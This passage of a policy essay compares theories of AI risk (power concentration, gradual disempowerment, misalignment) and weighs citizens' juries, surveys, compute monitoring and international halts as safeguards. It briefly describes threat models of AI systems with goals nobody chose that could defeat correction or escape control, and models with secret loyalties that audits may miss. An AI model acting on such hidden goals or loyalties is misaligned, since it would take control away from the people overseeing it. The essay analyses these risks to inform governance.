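### Where the accounts differ

Kemp included aligning dangerous AI systems among the things that would have to go right for the world to avoid catastrophe. But he sees misalignment as one hazard among several, and the people who keep producing hazards as the deeper problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that misaligned AI could kill everyone even if good people built it.

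| | Kemp | Gradual disempowerment | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause of the danger** | Small groups racing for profit, arms and status | Competition that replaces people with AI | Training methods that produce goals nobody chose |
| **Who ends up with power** | An elite, unless the system collapses | Possibly no human at all | The AI system |
| **Success** | The public can refuse a dangerous project | People keep real influence over the economy, culture and the state | Nobody builds a superintelligence without knowing how to control its goals |
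| **Evidence against it** | Leading companies give up a lead for safety's sake, or informed citizens vote to race | People keep their income and political influence long after AI takes their jobs | Very capable systems keep to the intended goals even when they could safely abandon them |

Kemp's account is the easiest to test now. Researchers could give randomly chosen citizens the same facts as a company's board and see whether they choose to race. A test of gradual disempowerment would take many years. Pensioners keep the vote and an income after they stop working, but they are only a rough guide to a society that no longer needs human workers, because younger workers still support them.

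Misalignment is the hardest theory to test safely. Good behaviour from today's systems is some evidence against it, but the theory is about systems that could defeat any attempt to correct them, and building one as a test would be dangerous. Reliable methods for reading a system's goals from its internal workings would help a great deal, because researchers could then check those goals before the system became too powerful to stop.

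### Democratic control and obedient machines

An elected government with no shareholders and no wish to dominate anyone could still build a superintelligence with unintended goals if its engineers used a training method that produces them. A long public debate and a fair vote beforehand would not change those goals. Democracy might still help earlier, since voters who heard the risks might refuse to go ahead. That is Kemp's main hope, and it depends on the public being more cautious than the companies and on other countries not going ahead regardless.

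Solving alignment would not be enough either, because a perfectly obedient system could still serve a tyrant, and might do so more reliably than a faulty one. Engineers could try to make the system refuse to help tyrants, but someone would have to decide who counts as a tyrant, and that person would probably work for the company or government that owns the system.

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 gives some support to both sides. He had co-led the company's team for controlling AI much smarter than people. When he left, he wrote on social media that people urgently needed to work out how to control such systems, and that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

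Yudkowsky and Soares could cite the first remark as an insider's admission that the problem of control was unsolved. Kemp could cite the second as a sign that the company put its products first despite knowing the danger. But this is only Leike's account of an employer he had fallen out with, and he soon joined Anthropic, which was also building advanced AI.

A leading company that doubted whether it could control its strongest model might use it only internally. That would keep a badly controlled system away from the public, though not necessarily from the company's own computers. It would also give a few people sole use of the world's most powerful AI, and hardly anyone outside the company could see what they did with it.

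## Citizens' juries and other safeguards

Kemp's main safeguard is the citizens' jury, a randomly selected group of people who hear evidence, deliberate and then decide or advise. Near the end of *Goliath's Curse* he imagines one in July 1945, ruling on whether to hold the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Germany had surrendered, Japan was close to defeat, and physicists had raised the possibility that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Kemp told Wismayer that 100 Americans picked by lottery would "almost certainly" have voted no. On The Great Simplification he added that he thinks a jury overseeing Exxon in the 1980s would never have let the company hide its climate research.

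The Exxon example is more convincing. Ordinary jurors would have gained nothing from hiding the research, and their children would have lived with the consequences. The Trinity jurors would have faced a harder choice, because the war was still killing Americans and the bomb might end it. They would also have heard from physicists such as Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division and had concluded that the atmosphere could not ignite. In a Gallup poll the month after the test, 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. By then they knew that the world had survived the test, so the poll doesn't show how a jury would have voted in July, but "almost certainly" still seems too strong.

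### A jury for an AI model

The same design could apply to a company that wants to train or release a powerful AI model. The version below is an illustration, not Kemp's proposal.

The organisers would first need a fair sample. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes an assembly of 40 randomly selected members in French-speaking Switzerland. To find them, the Center started from 7,000 random addresses, balanced for age and sex. People who accept such an invitation probably care more about AI than people who don't, and organisers can only partly correct for that.

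A jury's decision also depends partly on who happens to be selected. If 45% of the public would approve a model, a random jury of 40 would contain a majority in favour about 21% of the time, and a jury of 100 about 13%. If the company needed two-thirds of the 100 jurors, its chance of winning by luck would be close to zero. A two-thirds rule would also put the burden on the company to make its case, rather than on the public to prove danger.

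The jurors would hear from the company, from independent testers who had examined the model, and from critics. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the work between assemblies and specialists, which answers the objection many people would raise that the subject is too technical for jurors. Assemblies can decide how much risk a society should accept, set limits on emergency action in advance, and judge afterwards whether officials kept to those limits. Specialists should diagnose technical failures, because that takes speed, expertise and sometimes information that is dangerous to share.

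This division is sensible, but it works better for the Trinity test than for AI. Bethe could calculate whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but there is no comparable calculation for the chance that a new model will escape human control, and the experts' guesses differ enormously. The jurors would have to decide what a company may do while the experts disagree, and that decision is at least partly about values.

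Jurors could forbid training above a certain size, or allow training but forbid release. A separate jury for every model might be too slow, so one jury could set the rules, a regulator could apply them, and a later jury could check the regulator's work. Parliament would have to give the regulator power to fine the company or shut down its data centre. Otherwise the company could ignore the jury's decision. At present the companies make these decisions themselves. When OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1 in September 2026, Jasper Jackson of the newsletter Transformer thought the decision was good but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it.

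### What real assemblies have done

More than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar forums have now taken place, according to *New Paper*, an announcement by DemNext, which promotes them. DemNext says growing evidence suggests that they reduce polarization, but concedes that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

Some of the best evidence on polarization comes from America in One Room, a 2019 experiment by the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues. More than 500 registered US voters spent a long weekend discussing five major issues, while a control group only answered the survey questions. Those who deliberated moved closer together on policy and felt less hostile to the other party. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* reports a similar result from a weekend in Philadelphia with 175 voters. These events had trained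 moderators and balanced briefings, and nobody's job or fortune depended on the outcome, so they would have attracted far less lobbying than a jury that could block a product worth billions.

Citizens have also deliberated on AI itself. The 40 Swiss members agreed on 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberation in which 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. Both deliberations were about how to regulate AI that companies would build anyway, whereas a jury with Trinity-style powers could decide against building it. Forums run by AI companies are weaker still. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* criticizes them because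 the companies keep control of the agenda and aren't bound by the public's input.

A government can reject or weaken citizens' proposals when they aren't binding, as happened in France. In 2019, under pressure from the yellow-vest protests, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 randomly selected citizens and asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. They met over nine months and made 149 proposals, which Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others. For example, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. The members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

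Kemp cites the French assembly as evidence that informed citizens want more ambitious action than their leaders do. The assembly supports this claim, but it also shows how easily leaders can disregard such a body's conclusions.

### Can juries work for the whole world?

Hagens objected that juries work on a small scale, while dominance hierarchies operate on the largest scale. Kemp replied that large countries already let a few hundred representatives decide for everyone, and that a lottery would choose different people, fewer of them status-seekers. Statistical sampling supports his reply, since a random sample of 100 represents a country of 300 million about as accurately as it represents a city.

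Legitimacy is harder to scale. A jury of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. The US government seems unlikely to let such a jury stop an American company.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a mass consultation through chatbots, followed by online discussions between people and then national assemblies that feed into a global one. She notes that Meta has already run online deliberations with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in a week. The chatbot consultation would be fast, but it would depend on the companies that the public is supposed to control, and Landemore admits that their models have skewed values. The final document would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal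 Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break daily but with some damage to their reputations.

### What surveys say

Kemp told Hagens that surveys show majorities for a ban on killer robots in at least 25 countries, including all the major producers. A 28-country Ipsos survey published in 2021 found that 62% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for restrictions, and many of the 64% might approve a system they believed was safe.

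People can also hold alarming beliefs about AI without acting on them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Politicians have little reason to act on a fear that doesn't decide how people vote. Juries could help, because jurors have to spend several days on the question whatever their other worries.

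But jurors might become less cautious as they deliberate. Hagens noted that voters who care about the climate still want cheap energy. Jurors who heard that a new model might cure their relatives' illnesses could likewise decide to take the risk, and Kemp would then have to accept a race that the public had chosen.

### Remedies for other forms of power

Kemp doesn't think juries are enough on their own. He told Hagens that each form of power needs its own leveller, and he suggests several in his two interviews.

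| Form of power | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Unions that sell people's data on their behalf | Spy agencies can take data without paying |
| Control over movement | More open borders and less mass surveillance | One country cannot open another's borders |
| Weapons | Military transparency | People may see a drone fleet and still be unable to stop it |
| Corporate power | Payment for environmental and social damage | No company could pay for a global catastrophe |
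| Private wealth | A cap of $10 million per person | Power does not always depend on owning things |
| Skilled labour | Refusal to work for agents of doom | Somebody else may take the job |

A data union would bargain with Apple or Google for all its members, who now have to accept whatever terms appear on the screen. Members would get more money, but a company that paid for their data could still build the same surveillance system. To prevent that, the union would have to be willing to refuse a sale, and even then a company could often guess things about the members from their friends' data.

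Payment for damage works best for harms that occur regularly, such as pollution. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only the $500 billion it has, so its expected loss is $5 billion. It would have to pay in advance, for instance through compulsory insurance, to bear anything close to the full expected cost.

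The wealth cap is the most drastic proposal. Someone with 1% of a trillion-dollar company owns $10 billion, a thousand times the $10 million limit, and would have to give up almost all of it. Founders would then have much less money to spend on politics. But the company would keep its data centres, and whoever ran it could still be very powerful on a modest salary, just as a US president can order a nuclear strike without owning any missiles.

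### Refusing to work for AI companies

Kemp's advice to individuals is "don't be a dick", which includes not working for big tech, fossil fuel or arms companies. He compared the excuse that someone else would do the job to the reasoning of concentration camp guards. Hagens, who has friends at such companies, thought this unfair and said that a person could work at Exxon and do good elsewhere.

Yoshua Bengio made a gentler version of the appeal on 8 October 2026 in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026). He said he wasn't judging those who stayed, and granted that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough. He offered his nonprofit LawZero as an alternative employer. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to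 it.

Whether leaving helps depends on what the person could have done by staying. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September, in which he warned of extinction, had already attracted a lot of attention. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, although nobody knows how much the resignation contributed.

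But if all the worried employees left, the companies would lose the people most likely to object or blow the whistle. Staying also has risks. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired said their dismissals might have a "chilling" effect on colleagues (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). An employee who is hard to replace and has no influence over safety decisions has the best reason to leave.

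### Halting the race

People who fear misaligned AI want safeguards that apply to every developer, because a single careless company could cause a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, while other researchers ask for less. An open letter in October 2026 called for an international regulator and for companies to disclose AI breaches publicly, according to Nichols (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

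The obvious problem is rivals who refuse to join. Bengio recalls the Baruch plan of 1946, a US offer to put atomic weapons under international control. It failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

Landemore and Tang (2026) are more hopeful in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Say a country scores 10 if both sides slow down, 6 if it races, and 0 if it slows down while its rival races. It should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same, and inspections could give it that confidence.

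This works only if both governments would rather slow down together than win alone. If racing ahead of a slower rival scored 12, a country would race even when it trusted the other side, so a treaty would need penalties as well as inspectors. A government that doubts that AI is dangerous may well prefer to win alone.

Landemore and Tang also want a witness whom all sides believe, so they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds would not reassure Beijing or Washington. A citizens' assembly might judge fairly whether the inspectors were honest, but it couldn't find a hidden data centre by itself.

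### Do inspectors have to watch people?

Kemp told Hagens that people urgently need to learn how to get through future catastrophes without turning to mass surveillance. But a halt seems to require some surveillance, since someone has to check that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model.

Most of that checking could apply to machines. If a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second (round figures for illustration), about 29,000 chips would finish it in 100 days, while eight chips would need almost 1,000 years. Inspectors could therefore ignore home computers and concentrate on chip factories and large data centres, which are few and use a lot of electricity. Meters could record how much computing the chips did without copying anyone's messages.

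Better methods would make this harder. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a thousandth of the computing, eight chips could do it in a year. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, above which owners would need international monitoring. They also want to outlaw research into more efficient AI. Such a ban is much closer to what Kemp fears, because enforcing it would mean watching what scientists read, write and say to each other.

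Inspectors could monitor chips without monitoring people, at least while dangerous AI needs huge data centres. The longer a halt lasted, the more tempting it would be to extend the monitoring. A treaty could reduce this risk by limiting inspectors to counting chips and measuring their use, and by making any wider powers expire unless a new assembly renewed them. Even so, anyone who wanted to rule would want to control an agency that could switch off the world's largest computers.

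### Checks against AI-enabled coups

People who worry about coups are trying to stop a few insiders from taking control of AI that works. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI with open or secret loyalties, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that somebody could hack a country's military AI.

Each of these dangers has a possible safeguard. A legislature could require military systems to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gave them. Outside auditors could search models for hidden loyalties, although 80,000 Hours warns that even rigorous testing may miss them. Strong security inside a company would make it harder for one executive or a foreign spy to tamper with a model, especially if any change needed approval from several people. Against state surveillance, Barez and colleagues recommend technical defences such as default privacy protection and tools that help the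 public resist.

These checks can conflict with the other safeguards. The simplest way to police a halt might be to put all advanced AI into one closely guarded project, but whoever took control of that project would have no rivals. Publishing powerful models would spread power more widely but make a halt almost impossible to enforce. Secrecy protects a model from theft but can also hide its owners' plans from the public.

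### Why would the powerful agree?

Hagens told Kemp that meaningful reform seemed to be mostly in the hands of those with the most power, which he called "kind of a catch 22". Martin LeFevre, a critic writing in Scoop, asks who would impose citizens' assemblies even if people everywhere wanted them. Kemp had in effect conceded the point earlier in the interview. When Hagens asked whether Roman leaders would have listened to a warning from the future, Kemp said they almost certainly wouldn't have, because the remedy would have meant losing their dominance.

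Outside pressure can overcome some of this resistance. The French convention, for example, would probably not have existed without the protests. An unusually broad coalition has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge. Its endorsers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

The powerful also have reason to fear each other because, as 80,000 Hours points out, most of them would lose if a rival took everything. A company head who doesn't know who will win the race might accept audits and shared control as insurance, but would have much less reason to once clearly ahead.
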